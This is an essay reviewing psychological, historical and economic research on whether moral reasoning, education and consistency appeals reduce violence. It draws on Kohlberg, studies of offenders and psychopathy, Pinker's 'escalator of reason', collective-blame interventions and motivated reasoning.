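In Kohlberg's best-known dilemma, a woman is dying of cancer. A druggist has a medicine that might save her, but he charges ten times what it costs him to make. Her husband, Heinz, can raise only half the money, and the druggist won't lower the price or let him pay the rest later. Should Heinz steal the medicine? People can say yes or no at each of three levels:

| Level | A reason to steal | A reason not to steal |
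| --- | --- | --- |
| Preconventional (what suits me) | He would be lonely without her | He would go to prison |
| Conventional (what my group or the law expects) | A good husband looks after his wife | Society would fall apart if desperate people ignored the law |
| Postconventional (principles that laws themselves should meet) | Anyone's life matters more than a druggist's property | Other patients may need the same medicine, and their lives count equally |

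Each level contains two stages. The interviewer keeps asking why, and trained scorers compare each reason with sample answers in a manual, then work out which stage the person mostly uses. Whether Heinz steals makes no difference to the score. Many researchers instead use questionnaires that list reasons and ask people to rate them. Later followers of Kohlberg dropped the idea that a person is at one stage at a time, and think most people can reason at several levels.

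The score depends on a person's reasons, so a high score doesn't by itself imply opposition to violence. The man in the bar is reasoning at the lowest level if he lowers his fist because he is afraid of the police, and at a higher one if he hits the stranger out of loyalty to a friend. To predict less violence, Kohlberg's followers have to add that better reasons usually count against harming people. *Cuing moral transcendence reduces support for torture* (Callaghan and Hansen, 2016) cites a study that supports this, in which people wrote arguments for and against the death penalty. Scorers rated the arguments against it as more advanced, even when the writer favoured the death penalty. This may be because good reasoning does tend to count against killing. But critics have accused Kohlberg's theory of a liberal bias, and if the scoring manual favours liberal conclusions, that would produce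 part of any link between high scores and opposition to violence.

### How offenders score

Young offenders tend to reason at lower stages than other people their age. *Effectiveness of Moral Developmental Interventions for Youth Engaged in Delinquent Behavior* (Heynen, Hoogsteder and colleagues, 2023) cites several meta-analyses, or statistical summaries of many studies, that agree on this. The 2006 meta-analysis covers 50 studies and reports a gap of *d* = 0.76, which means the average non-offender scores higher than about 78 per cent of offenders. The gap remains after allowing for social class, sex, age and intelligence. However, it was wider when the scorers knew which young people were offenders, which suggests that expectations influenced some of the scoring.

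Moral reasoning also predicts who will offend again. *Moral development and recidivism* pools 19 studies of 15,992 offenders, and those with more mature moral thinking reoffended less (*r* = 0.20). The link with moral emotions such as guilt was weaker (*r* = 0.11). The correlation for moral reasoning was 0.57 when offenders had to produce their own arguments and 0.16 when they only had to recognise good ones. Recognising a good argument is easier than thinking of one, so a questionnaire may credit people with reasoning they would never do unprompted. But a fluent talker may do better in an interview without being any more moral.

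There are at least three ways to explain these correlations without supposing that reasoning restrains anyone:

1. Offending may change how people reason. The 2006 gap was larger among young people in custody, and a boy who has spent a year in a place where the strongest inmates make the rules may well learn to think mainly about punishment and advantage.
2. Something else may cause both. Heynen and colleagues mention childhood maltreatment and poor impulse control, and either could plausibly lead to fights and also leave a boy with little practice in talking through moral problems.
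3. Offenders may give the reasons that suit what they have already done, which is rationalisation.

Besides, most of these studies count offences of all kinds, so they tell us more about crime than about violence.

### Teaching offenders to reason better

If poor moral reasoning causes crime, improving it should reduce crime. In a typical moral education programme, young offenders argue about dilemmas in a group, in the hope that they will adopt the better reasons they hear. Some programmes add training in social skills and anger control. Heynen and colleagues pooled 11 studies that measured moral judgement afterwards and 11 that measured reoffending. Moral judgement improved by *d* = 0.39, but reoffending did not change (*d* = 0.03).

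This is weaker evidence than it seems that better reasoning does not restrain people, because only two studies measured both outcomes. In most cases we don't know whether the young people whose reoffending the researchers counted had learned to reason any better. The eight studies of moral judgement that did not assign people at random found an average gain of 0.49, while the three that did found 0.03. With so few studies, that difference could be due to chance, but the randomised studies are more reliable, and they give little reason to think that the teaching worked. The two studies of violent offenders also found almost no gain in moral judgement (0.08). The estimate for reoffending is also imprecise enough to be compatible with a modest benefit or a modest harm.

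Heynen and colleagues suggest that the programmes were too narrow, since trauma, impulsiveness and a lack of guilt or empathy also contribute to crime. They also warn that teaching self-control without moral content may just produce more effective criminals. The Chicago school programme is somewhat reassuring, since it seems to have reduced arrests for violent crime without preaching.

### A story about hiding a family from the SS

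Kohlberg had some evidence about behaviour, because he worked with Stanley Milgram and found that the best moral reasoners were the likeliest to refuse orders to give someone electric shocks. But he did not change how anyone reasoned. Callaghan and Hansen tried to do so, for a few minutes, by giving each participant one of three stories:

- A classmate you find annoying has given you a Valentine's card, and you would rather not give one back (personal interest).
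- You are alone at a red light at three in the morning, and would like to drive through it (keeping the rules).
- You live in Nazi-occupied France, and a neighbour asks you to hide a Jewish family from the SS (principle above law).

Participants chose what to do and then rated five statements that reflected the theme of their story, on a scale that made it hard to disagree. Next they read about two detainees, Malik, who had never been violent but probably knew about a planned attack, and Farid, who had a violent past but probably knew nothing useful. For each man, participants marked which of 16 harsh interrogation techniques, such as sensory deprivation, would be appropriate.

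They approved of few, on average about two and a half for Farid and slightly fewer for Malik. People who had read about the Jewish family approved of fewer than people who had read about the Valentine's card (*d* = 0.40 for Malik and 0.29 for Farid). Both groups were equally keen to punish the detainees and to get information from them, but these wishes were less closely linked to approval of torture among people who had read about the Jewish family. Their wish for information correlated with approval at 0.05, compared with 0.40 among people who had read about the card. People seem to have kept their goals but become less likely to see torture as a way of reaching them. The stories had no effect on support for "severe interrogation" in the abstract.

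It is hard to say what caused the difference, because the stories differ in more than their level of reasoning. One is about a card and another is about genocide. Anyone who has just imagined lying to a Nazi patrol may dislike torture because it reminds him of the Nazis, without having reasoned about principles. Callaghan and Hansen admit that the stories differ in this way, but reply that thoughts of death usually make people harsher towards foreigners, so the genocide story should have worked against their hypothesis. They also point out that people approved of fewer techniques the more strongly they agreed with the statements about principle, and of more techniques the more strongly they agreed with those about self-interest. But selfish people may have favoured torture to begin with. No group read a neutral story, so we can't tell whether the story about the Jewish family lowered support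 for torture or the one about the Valentine's card raised it.

Of the 734 people who began, 248 stopped when they reached the story, and the final sample was 401. The dropouts were spread fairly evenly across the three groups. The researchers measured opinions only once, minutes after the story.

### When young Colombians think violence is right

The people in that experiment were judging a kind of violence that few of them would ever commit. In *Is Violence Ever Right?*, Dedios Sanguineti and Jovchelovitch interviewed 63 people aged 14 to 24 who live with violence in two poor urban neighbourhoods in Colombia. Thirty-three belonged to gangs and 30 to groups that try to build peace. The interviewer asked whether it is morally right to use violence for each of eight reasons. If someone said yes, she asked follow-up questions and counted the answer only if the person meant that the violence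 was right, not just that everyone does it.

| Reason for violence | Gang members who call it right | Peacebuilders who call it right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Self-defence | 82% | 77% |
| Honour | 58% | 10% |
| Punishment | 56% | 40% |
| Defending the group | 49% | 10% |
| Reputation | 36% | 3% |
| Revenge | 30% | 17% |
| An authority's lead | 18% | 13% |
| God's orders | 0% | 0% |

Only the differences for honour, group and reputation are statistically significant, though the sample is too small to detect moderate differences reliably. The gang members did not approve of violence in general, and most of the peacebuilders accepted it in self-defence. Both groups gave elaborate accounts of why violence happens and knew the same unwritten rules about retaliation.

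The gang members and peacebuilders differed most over who can be a victim. Two-thirds of the gang members talked about harm done by one group to another, but only two of the peacebuilders did. If a group can be hurt, insulting one member injures all of them, and hitting back becomes a kind of self-defence. One girl of 16 or 17 said that her friends would back each other in a fight even when the other person was right, because "the group always comes first". Kohlberg's scorers would probably call this conventional reasoning, since it rests on loyalty, and so rank it above avoiding fights for fear of prison.

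Dedios Sanguineti and Jovchelovitch conclude that these are real moral reasons and not excuses. The interviews can't establish that, because the boys were already in gangs and had probably already fought. A boy may join a gang because he believes that an insult to one is an insult to all, or he may adopt that belief later to explain his fights to himself. Interviewing boys before and after they join would help distinguish these explanations.

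### Runaway trolleys

Many experiments on reflection use sacrificial dilemmas, in which someone can save several people by harming one. In one, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless you push a sixth off a footbridge into its path. Most people think pushing the person is wrong. In another, you can save the five by switching the trolley to a side track, where it will kill one person, and most people accept that.

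The psychologist Joshua Greene's explanation is that intuition makes people respect rights and duties, so they refuse to push, while deliberation makes them add up the consequences, so they are readier to kill one to save five. If he is right, reflection makes people more willing to do this kind of harm. *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence* (2025) describes an early test in which people read dilemmas while digits ran across the screen. Those who had to press a key whenever they saw a 5 took longer to approve of the killing, as Greene had predicted, supposedly because the task used up attention they needed to add up lives.

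The wider evidence gives his theory little support. Rehren (2024), in *The effect of cognitive load, ego depletion, induction and time restriction*, pooled 68 studies with 14,003 participants. Researchers had either encouraged reflection, for instance by telling people to think carefully or making them wait, or hindered it by means such as hurrying or tiring them. Reflection made people slightly more willing to sacrifice the one (*g* = 0.06), but the effect just missed statistical significance. After Rehren corrected for probable publication bias, the effect was zero or slightly negative. In one large experiment from this pool, reported in *Intuition and Moral Decision-Making*, people chose the sacrifice in 48.6 per cent of dilemmas when hurried and in 45.3 per cent when they had to wait.

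Looking for reasons may affect moral judgment more than taking extra time does. Ng, Luke and Gawronski (2023), in *Thinking About Reasons for One's Choices Increases Sensitivity to Moral Norms*, told some people to think about reasons for their answers and others to rely on intuition. Their 48 dilemmas varied in whether the benefits exceeded the costs, and in whether a moral rule called for action or forbade it. This let them separate caring about consequences, caring about rules and preferring not to act, which a single yes or no to the footbridge dilemma mixes together. Kara-Yakoubian (2025), in *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas*, reports that those who thought about reasons paid more attention to moral rules such as "do not lie" in all three experiments, which had 165, 249 and 503 participants, but more attention to consequences in only one. The time they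 spent did not explain the results, which fits the finding that the Chicago police training improved officers' interpretations without slowing them down. The researchers did not control which reasons people thought of, so people may have moved towards the answers that are easiest to defend.

We can learn little about street fights from this. Nobody on the footbridge is angry, and nobody gains anything by pushing. The person who pushes wants to save lives and knows for certain that it will work, whereas the man in the bar is trying to work out whether anyone has wronged him. Rehren also counted only judgements about what is right, and left out studies of what people did or said they would do. The dilemmas can't identify people who are unlikely to hurt others either, because a careful person who adds up the lives and a callous person who doesn't mind pushing would get the same score. According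 to *Beyond Trolleyology* (2024), people with strong psychopathic traits are more willing than others to endorse sacrificing the one.

### Psychopathy

Psychopathy is a personality pattern that includes a lack of remorse and empathy, manipulation of other people, and persistent antisocial behaviour. People who have it seem to show that someone can know what is right and not be restrained by it:

1. If knowing right from wrong were enough to restrain people, those who know it equally well would be about equally harmful.
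2. Psychopathic people know right from wrong about as well as others do.
3. Psychopathic people do more harm.
4. So knowing right from wrong is not enough (from 1, 2 and 3).

The third step is well supported. *Psychopathy and dangerousness* combines earlier meta-analyses covering about 77,000 participants and gives a correlation of 0.284 between psychopathy and measures such as violent reoffending and self-reported aggression. Part of this correlation may be circular, because clinicians look for antisocial behaviour, among other things, when they assess psychopathy.

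The second step is the controversial one, but two papers support it. Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld's *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?* (2016) pooled the research on psychopathy and moral judgement and found only a weak link between them. Tassy, Deruelle and colleagues' *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment* (2013) found that people with many psychopathic traits differed from others in what they would choose to do in a dilemma, but not in what they judged to be right.

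Some of the evidence against a link between better moral reasoning and less aggression comes from a test that asks people to tell moral wrongs, such as hitting someone, from breaches of convention, such as talking in class. Most people think hitting would still be wrong if the teacher allowed it, but talking would not. According to *Morality, Risk-Taking and Psychopathic Tendencies*, the psychologist James Blair found that psychopathic patients struggled to make this distinction. Aharoni and colleagues later told people that exactly half the wrongs on a list were moral, and found that those with higher psychopathy scores sorted them no worse. *Psychopaths and blame* objects that this hint made the task easier. Intelligence explained 54 per cent of the variation in the answers, so clever people may have worked out what others would say without seeing any moral difference themselves. People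 who scored high on the emotional traits of psychopathy, such as lack of empathy, did sort the wrongs less well.

Two other findings count against the second step. In the 2006 meta-analysis of young offenders, the gap in moral reasoning was among the largest for those with psychopathic disorder, so they may know that hitting is wrong and still be poor at saying why. *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* (Cardinale and Marsh, 2015) reports three studies in which psychopathy barely affected judgements about hurting people physically but impaired judgements about frightening them. The judgements about fear also predicted instrumental aggression, which is aggression used to get something. A robber who sees little wrong in terrifying a shopkeeper may therefore be acting in line with his own moral judgement.

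So the second step is probably true of the plainest cases, such as whether it is wrong to injure someone, and false of some others. This supports a weaker conclusion, that more instruction about right and wrong is unlikely to stop people who agree that an injury would be wrong and inflict it anyway. Hume would say that they lack a passion, such as benevolence, that the judgement could serve. But moral reasoning can still help people who do care to work out whom their act would hurt and whether their grievance justifies it.

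## Applying the same standard to everyone, and the long-run decline of violence

A person can care a great deal about some people and leave everyone else out. The Colombian gang members were loyal to their friends, which is partly why they fought other people's friends. The philosopher Peter Singer argued in *The Expanding Circle* (1981) that reasoning pushes people to include outsiders, and the psychologist Steven Pinker later used the idea to help explain why, on his figures, violence has declined over the centuries. Together their argument goes roughly like this:

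1. If I want other people to accept what I do to them, I have to give reasons that they can accept too.
2. "It was good for me" isn't such a reason, because my benefit is no more a reason for you than your benefit is for me.
3. So I can't treat my interests as more important than yours merely because they are mine (from 1 and 2).
4. "They belong to my family" or "they belong to my nation" works no better, since mine is one family or nation among many.
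5. So if I reason consistently, I end up counting the interests of everyone who has interests (from 3 and 4).
6. People are less likely to harm someone whose interests they count.
7. So better reasoning should reduce violence (from 5 and 6).

Step 1 applies only to people who want the other side's agreement. A slave owner needs to justify himself only to other slave owners, who will accept "they belong to us" as a reason. Singer replies that reasoning is hard to stop halfway. He compares it to an escalator, because someone who steps on cannot know in advance how far it will take him. Someone who has learned to give his neighbours reasons that don't favour himself will sooner or later notice that those reasons still favour his neighbours over outsiders.

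Consistency also doesn't determine which rule people should apply. Two gentlemen who believe that any insulted man may demand a duel are impartial, even though one of them may be killed. Pinker therefore adds two conditions, that reasoners care about their own well-being and that they live among other reasoners who can hurt them and understand what they say. Someone who tells his neighbour "it's bad for you to hurt me" has then committed himself to "it's bad for me to hurt you", because swapping "me" and "you" makes no logical difference. This gives both gentlemen a reason to give up duelling, but it gives a strong group much less reason to spare a weak one that can't do it much harm in return.

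### Pinker's escalator of reason

In *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), Pinker turned Singer's image of an escalator into a claim about history, which he called the "escalator of reason". He relies on the philosopher James Flynn's finding that each generation does better than the last on the same IQ questions. A typical person of 1910 would score about 70 by today's standards. The gains are largest in abstract reasoning, such as saying what a pound and an inch have in common, and Pinker thinks the most likely causes are longer schooling and more work with symbols.

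Pinker suggests that people who get better at abstraction also get better at stepping outside their own point of view. Theodore Roosevelt wrote that he believed nine out of ten Indians were better dead, and that he wouldn't like to look too closely into the tenth. Roosevelt wasn't stupid, but he never applied to Native Americans the consideration he gave his own race. Today adults teach small children that there are good and bad people of every colour. Pinker calls the resulting improvement a "moral Flynn effect". Singer's summary, quoted in Big Think's *Steven Pinker on Reason and the Decline of Violence*, credits this effect with the long peace between the great powers after 1945 and the movements for equal rights.

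Pinker does not think morality in general makes people peaceful. He writes that more people have surely been killed as rough justice, in religious and revolutionary wars, as punishment for victimless crimes, and in genocides meant to create utopia than have been killed simply for gain. He attributes this to the moral sense covering much more than harm. People also see betrayal, impurity and disobedience as wrongs that deserve punishment, which gives them more people to punish. He therefore puts his hopes in reason, which can reduce the number of things people treat as wrong.

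Reasoning can also justify violence. An inquisitor who believes that heretics drag others into eternal torment can reason correctly that he should burn one to save a hundred. Pinker answers that such a man starts from a falsehood, and that better reasoning would have exposed it, as it exposed the beliefs that Jews poison wells and that kings rule by divine right. The political scientist Robert Jervis (2011) doubts this. In *Pinker the Prophet*, he wonders whether people who burned witches in the seventeenth century or believed in fascism in the 1930s were any worse at consistent, abstract reasoning than we are. He also points out that reasoning produced some of the violence of open societies, as when the United States and Britain bombed German and Japanese civilians after calculating that it would help them win.

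Pinker argues that creatures who can reason and talk will "sooner or later" discover the benefits of non-violence. Big Think objects that people could do both tens of thousands of years ago. Pinker says that they first needed literacy, cities and long-distance travel. If so, those developments need explaining, and some of them may have reduced violence without improving anyone's reasoning.

### Asking people to blame their own group

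The Colombian boys thought that an insult to one member injured the whole group. People reason in a related way when they hold a whole group responsible for what one member did, and so see any member as a suitable target for revenge. Someone who blames other groups this way but not his own is being inconsistent, and psychologists can point this out to him and see how he responds.

Bruneau, Kteily and Falk (2018), in *Interventions Highlighting Hypocrisy Reduce Collective Blame of Muslims*, first asked 193 non-Muslim Americans how responsible Muslims in general were for the Paris attacks of November 2015, on a scale from 0 to 100. The average answer was 36. People who gave higher answers were also more hostile to Muslims on every other measure, including readiness to sign petitions against them (*r* = 0.56).

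The researchers then compared eight short videos made by activists, comedians and journalists, showing each to a different random group. Only one clearly reduced collective blame. In it, a Muslim American woman says in an interview that people blame all Muslims for Muslim terrorists but don't blame all Christians for Christian extremists. A separate sample of people asked to predict this video's effect expected it to have none.

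The interview could have influenced viewers through something other than its argument, such as a likeable guest, so the researchers next replaced the video with a set of questions. Participants first said how responsible they themselves were, and how responsible white Americans were, for each of three recent massacres by white supremacists, in Charleston, Norway and Wisconsin. Almost everyone answered close to zero. They then said how responsible particular Muslims, such as Ahmad, a bank teller in Jordan, were for an attack by Muslim extremists, and only after that how responsible Muslims in general were.

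| Test | People in the whole study | Average blame after the comparison | Average blame without it | *d* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Video | 1,765 | 21 | 30 | 0.29 |
| Video, repeated | 582 | 20 | 30 | 0.31 |
| Questions | 593 | 18 | 35 | 0.47 |
| Questions, repeated | 585 | 12 | 34 | 0.78 |

After the first set of questions, people also supported slightly fewer anti-Muslim policies (*d* = 0.23) and were slightly less likely to sign the petitions (*d* = 0.26). The video didn't clearly change views on policy.

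Correcting people's facts achieved much less. In the same study as the first set of questions, another group guessed what share of recent terrorist attacks in Europe Muslims had committed. The average guess was 39 per cent. The researchers then told them that the answer was less than 2 per cent, and corrected similar guesses about murders by Muslim extremists and by refugees. This group then blamed Muslims in general just as much as people who had been told nothing (37 against 35). Hume thought that a passion yields once a person sees that it rests on a false belief, but these people's blame did not fall even after they learned that they had been wrong by a factor of about twenty. Perhaps it had never depended on the numbers. They may also have disliked being caught out, which is how Bruneau and colleagues explain the failure of some of the videos. In one, an interviewer reads people violent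 passages from the "Quran" and then reveals that he was reading from a Bible.

There are at least three possible explanations for why the questions work. Bruneau and colleagues think people dislike being inconsistent, so once they have excused their own group, they excuse the other. *Partisan Animosity as Blame* suggests that people come to doubt their standing to blame anyone, as in "who am I to judge?". Or someone who has just put a slider near zero ten times may simply leave it there the eleventh time. The immediate results can't rule this out, so it matters whether the effect lasts.

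In a preregistered study in Spain that followed people for a year, participants read about three attacks by white Europeans, rated their own and white Europeans' responsibility, and then read about Fatima, a Muslim woman who owned a bakery. Bruneau, Kteily and Urbiola (2020), in *A collective blame hypocrisy intervention enduringly reduces hostility towards Muslims*, report that the effect was still present after a month and after a year, and that a second study replicated the benefits. Accounts written for the public differ over the size of the effect and how well it lasted. Berger (2019), in *A simple intervention enduringly reduces anti-Muslim sentiment*, a press article from the lead researcher's university, gives 10 against about 40 for blame on the first day and describes the difference as steady for a year. Reynolds (2019), in *Simple "hypocrisy intervention" reduces collective blaming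 of Muslims for extremism*, gives 16 against 44 and describes only "a trend" after a year. Cosmos' *A better way to play the blame game* reports that the study included more than 600 people and that some of the blame had returned after a year.

Even the cautious version of the result is impressive for an exercise that takes about a minute. Muslim extremists attacked Spain between the first and second rounds, killing 16 people, and those who had done the exercise blamed Muslims in general for the attack less than the others did. A habit of moving a slider probably doesn't explain this, because it wouldn't last a month. The effect was strongest in people who said they valued consistency, as we would expect from Singer's argument.

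Researchers who had worked with Bruneau found something similar with other material. In *Reducing Islamophobia* (2022), Moore-Berg, Hameiri and colleagues tested 11 videos on 2,276 Americans and found that three still had an effect a month later. In one of the 11, a woman whose relatives had died in a hate crime asks viewers to compare news coverage of murders of Muslims by white extremists with coverage of murders of white people by Muslims. The successful videos seem to have worked partly because viewers recognized this media bias. But no independent team appears to have repeated the blame questions. The study closest in setting is *Increasing Perceived Outgroup Heterogeneity Following Exposure to Extreme Violence*, by Ushomirsky, Hasson and colleagues. After the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, they tried to persuade Jewish Israelis that Palestinians differ from one another. Several messages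 worked, including examples of Palestinians who behaved admirably and a reminder that leaders are not the whole people. This is evidence that people can change their view of an enemy group in wartime, but the study did not test appeals to consistency.

None of these experiments measured violence. Their effect also depended on people initially excusing their own group. Someone who thinks all white Americans share the guilt of a white gunman can be consistent by blaming all Muslims too, and can end up resenting both groups.

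### Does schooling reduce crime?

If schools teach the kind of reasoning that Pinker has in mind, people with more schooling should be less violent. They are, but children who stay at school longer also tend to come from calmer and richer homes. To separate the effect of schooling from that of family background, economists study laws that made some children stay at school longer than others. American states raised their school-leaving ages at different times, and Lance Lochner and Enrico Moretti (2004) used these changes to estimate that an extra year of school made men less likely to go to prison. Arrests fell most for violent crimes. A one-year rise in a state's average schooling cut arrests for murder and assault by almost 30 per cent, and those for burglary and larceny by about 6 per cent. In Sweden, which lengthened compulsory schooling in some districts before others, Randi Hjalmarsson,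 Helena Holmlund and Matthew Lindquist estimated that an extra year cut a man's chance of being convicted by about 7 per cent and of going to prison by about 15 per cent.

So schooling does seem to reduce crime, and in America violent crime in particular, but it is unclear whether it does so by improving anyone's reasoning. Lochner and Moretti think that higher wages account for much of the effect, since a man with a good job has more to lose from a fight. The short-term effect of being in school is different. Brian Jacob and Lars Lefgren compared ordinary school days with days when pupils stayed at home because their teachers had training. When school was in session, young people committed 14 per cent less property crime but 28 per cent more violent crime, presumably because school put hundreds of teenagers in one place.

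### Has violence declined?

Pinker estimates that western Europe's homicide rate fell from about 40 per 100,000 people a year in the fourteenth century to 1.3 at the end of the twentieth. He also estimates that about 15 per cent of people in stateless societies died violently, roughly five times the share who died from war, genocide and man-made famine in the twentieth century. Most historians accept the fall in European homicide. The figure for stateless societies is less certain, because it comes from a few excavated sites and studied tribes. The anthropologist Brian Ferguson argues that Pinker's list includes too many unusually violent cases.

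Pinker counts deaths in proportion to population. Hendrickson (2013), in *Swords into Syllogisms*, objects that this offers little comfort, and thinks readers with Auschwitz on their minds won't be much moved to learn that the Mongols killed a larger share of humanity than the Nazis did. That is a fair complaint about how to weigh suffering. But whether people have become less violent depends on how likely a person is to kill or be killed, and the proportion is the right measure of that.

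Trends in war are harder to judge than trends in murder. A few enormous wars account for most of the deaths, so a long quiet spell may be luck. The computer scientist Aaron Clauset (2018) analysed 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003 and concluded that the peace since 1945 would have to last another 100 to 140 years before anyone could distinguish it statistically from a chance lull. Pinker has answered such criticism by saying that he was describing what had happened and never promised that great wars couldn't return.

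Organised violence has increased since Pinker published his book in 2011. He wrote then that the first decade of the century had seen far fewer war deaths than any of the previous five. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program, a Swedish research group that counts armed conflicts, recorded more deaths from organised violence in 2022 than in any year since the Rwandan genocide of 1994, mainly because of the wars in Ethiopia and Ukraine. Its figures for 2024, published in 2025, show 61 conflicts involving at least one state, the most since the series began in 1946, and almost 160,000 people killed. That is about 2 in every 100,000 people worldwide, still far below the rate in the 1940s. Pinker allowed for setbacks, writing that reason has not pushed steadily in one direction. But a theory that allows for setbacks of any size is hard to test, and deaths rose between 2011 and 2022 without a collapse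 in test scores.

Even a well-established decline in violence wouldn't show that reasoning caused it. European murder rates had been falling for centuries before the rise in IQ scores that Flynn measured, and Pinker himself explains much of that fall by stronger states and the growth of trade. Jervis notes that war between states continued while other kinds of violence declined, and that more self-control in individuals doesn't necessarily mean more self-control between groups. IQ scores also rose through two world wars and the crime wave of the 1960s and 1970s. Pinker cites studies in which people who reason better commit fewer violent crimes and hold less racist views, other things being equal. Jervis replies that clever people may just be quicker to absorb the values around them. If he is right, clever people in a society with murderous values should be at least as murderous as everyone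 else.

### Educated killers

In 1932 the League of Nations invited Albert Einstein to discuss a question of his choice with anyone he liked, and he wrote to Sigmund Freud, the founder of psychoanalysis, to ask whether anything could free people from war. Their letters were published as *Why War?*. Einstein thought a small group that profits from war could make millions sacrifice their lives because people have a lust for hatred and destruction, which those in power can whip up through schools, the press and the churches. In his experience, intellectuals gave in to mass suggestion most easily, because they encounter life on the printed page rather than directly. Freud replied that the ideal would be a community of people who had subjected their instincts to the dictatorship of reason, but he thought this was probably utopian. He put more trust in whatever creates emotional ties between people.

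Nazi Germany is the standard example of highly educated people organising mass murder. Of the 15 men who met at Wannsee in January 1942 to organise the murder of Europe's Jews, eight held doctorates. Otto Rasch, whose unit shot more than 33,000 Jews at Babyn Yar in Kyiv in September 1941, had two doctorates. The historian Michael Wildt studied 221 leading men of the Reich Security Main Office, which ran the SS's police and intelligence services, and found that about two-thirds had been to university and about a third had a doctorate.

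These figures show that a man could complete the most demanding education of his day, use it to plan a genocide, and see no contradiction, but not that education made anybody more murderous. The men at Wannsee were senior officials, many of them lawyers, and German lawyers often took doctorates. A meeting of officials of the same rank about railway timetables might have included as many doctorates.

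Pinker replies that Nazism was a throwback, a revolt against the Enlightenment that rested on false beliefs, and that errors on this scale survive only where people can't argue freely. This explanation fits Germany after 1933 but not the years before, when the country had a free press and some of the best universities in the world. Nazi students had access to the counterarguments and weren't persuaded, and in 1931 they won control of the national students' union.

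Engineers are a better test, because the sociologist Diego Gambetta and the political scientist Steffen Hertog compared them with other graduates. They collected the biographies of several hundred members of violent Islamist groups. Among those whose university subject is known, more than two in five had studied engineering, several times the share expected from the number of engineering students. Engineers were almost absent from violent left-wing groups. A general failure of education can't explain this pattern. Gambetta and Hertog think engineering attracts more people who like order and clear answers, and that in much of the Middle East it also produced many ambitious graduates for whom there were no good jobs.

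Education and disappointment may have combined to fuel violence in Rwanda as well. Friedman (2013), in *Local Economic Conditions and Participation in the Rwandan Genocide*, compared the number of people whom local courts accused of taking part in the 1994 genocide with data from the 1991 census. More people took part where the Hutu, the majority in whose name the killers acted, were better educated and where more of them were out of work. Only the schooling of the unemployed predicted participation. The education and employment of the Tutsi, the main victims, made no clear difference, which counts against the idea that killers went where there was most to envy or steal. *Subnational Determinants Of Killing In Rwanda*, by the sociologist Hollie Nyseth Brehm, compared 142 communes and, according to Wahutu (2017), also found that the violence was often worse where many people were educated.

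Some of this may be because educated people, as Friedman notes, may be easier to mobilise for any kind of mass action. Pinker could also fairly say that an extra year or two of lessons is no test of abstract reasoning in a country where few people had gone beyond primary school. But a similarly modest amount of extra schooling appears to reduce murder in America. Extra schooling went with fewer killings where killing led to prison and a lost job, but with more where the government was calling on people to kill.

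## Motivated reasoning about one's own side and the enemy

An educated person can back a murderous government and still feel that he has weighed the evidence fairly, because what he wants to believe can influence how he weighs it. The standard account of how this happens comes from the psychologist Ziva Kunda (1990), in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*. Kunda distinguishes two goals a person may have when he reasons. He may want the right answer, whatever it turns out to be, or he may want a particular answer. In the second case, she thinks, he reasons roughly like this:

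1. He searches his memory for facts and rules that would support the conclusion he wants, without noticing that the search is one-sided.
2. If what he remembers isn't enough, he combines it into new beliefs that would support the conclusion.
3. He accepts welcome evidence quickly and looks hard for flaws in unwelcome evidence.
4. He draws the conclusion only if his case seems good enough to persuade a neutral observer. If it doesn't, he reluctantly gives the conclusion up.

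Motivated reasoning doesn't let people believe whatever they like. Students persuaded that introverts do better academically were quicker than other students to recall times they had been shy or quiet. But extraverts who heard this still rated themselves as much more extraverted than introverts did. In another experiment, students who had been led to endorse police brutality on campus then opposed it less than other students did, but they still opposed it.

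Peter Ditto and David Lopez (1992) tested the third step by giving people a paper strip that supposedly detected an enzyme deficiency in their saliva. The strip never changed colour. People who believed this was bad news waited longer before accepting the result than people who believed it was good news, and were more likely to retest themselves.

### A bombed hospital

On 3 October 2015 an American gunship attacked a hospital run by the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) in the Afghan city of Kunduz, killing at least 42 people. An American whose brother is in the army might read the first reports hoping that the army did nothing wrong.

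He remembers that the Taliban often hide among civilians, but doesn't think of earlier American strikes that hit the wrong people. He also remembers that a hospital can lose its legal protection if fighters attack from it, but not that the attacker must normally give a warning first. Afghan officials say Taliban fighters were inside, and he believes them. MSF says there were no armed men in the building and that it had given the American military the hospital's coordinates. He suspects the charity would say this whether or not it was true. The officials also have something to protect, but he hasn't considered that.

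Within days the American commander in Afghanistan said his forces had struck the hospital by mistake. The brother can no longer persuade a neutral observer that the strike was justified, so he moves to the nearest conclusion he can defend, that it was a tragic accident. The military's own investigation later concluded that the crew had mistaken the hospital for a nearby building held by the Taliban, so he may well be right. Motivated reasoning can lead to a true belief, and his reasoning was motivated, since he would probably not have been so patient if the gunship had been Russian.

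Toshkov and Mazepus (2026), in *Motivated causal judgments and responsibility for civilian casualties in military conflicts*, swapped the two sides of a conflict in an experiment. In July 2022, five months after Russia invaded Ukraine, they gave 1,200 people in Poland short fictional stories about fighting in a city. In one story, a platoon fires a rocket at enemy soldiers sheltering in an empty building, but misses and kills 60 civilians. In another, the soldiers have moved into a building where civilians live. In a third, civilians move into a building where soldiers are sheltering, and the soldiers fail to leave. Some participants read that the attackers were Russian and the defenders Ukrainian, and others read the reverse.

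In every story, people held the attackers more responsible for the deaths when the attackers were Russian. They also blamed defending soldiers more when those soldiers were Russian. Moving soldiers into a building full of civilians did not significantly reduce the attackers' share of the blame, although the details of the story mattered in a separate experiment that left out the nationalities.

Poles were judging an army they supported rather than their own, which may understate how people excuse their own soldiers. A bigger problem is that Russia had started the war, and a person who thinks an aggressor is responsible for every death in his war would blame the Russians more even without bias. Someone might also sincerely expect Russian troops to be more careless. Psychologists raised the same problem in the 1970s about nearly all the evidence for motivated reasoning, since people often want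 to believe what they already have grounds to believe. Kunda's reply draws on experiments in which people change their minds after arguing for something they oppose, but change them much less if they can attribute their discomfort to something else, such as a pill. This suggests that the discomfort contributes to the change. The Polish experiment did not include such a test.

### Changing the standard

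Some people are more reluctant than others to blame their own side. In *Ingroup glorification, moral disengagement, and justice in the context of collective violence*, Leidner, Castano and colleagues (2010) gave people in the United States and Britain reports of coalition troops mistreating prisoners and civilians. Those who thought their nation superior to others demanded less justice for the victims. Attachment to the nation alone had no such effect. So people can care about their own side without excusing it, and the excuses seem to come from needing it to be better than the others.

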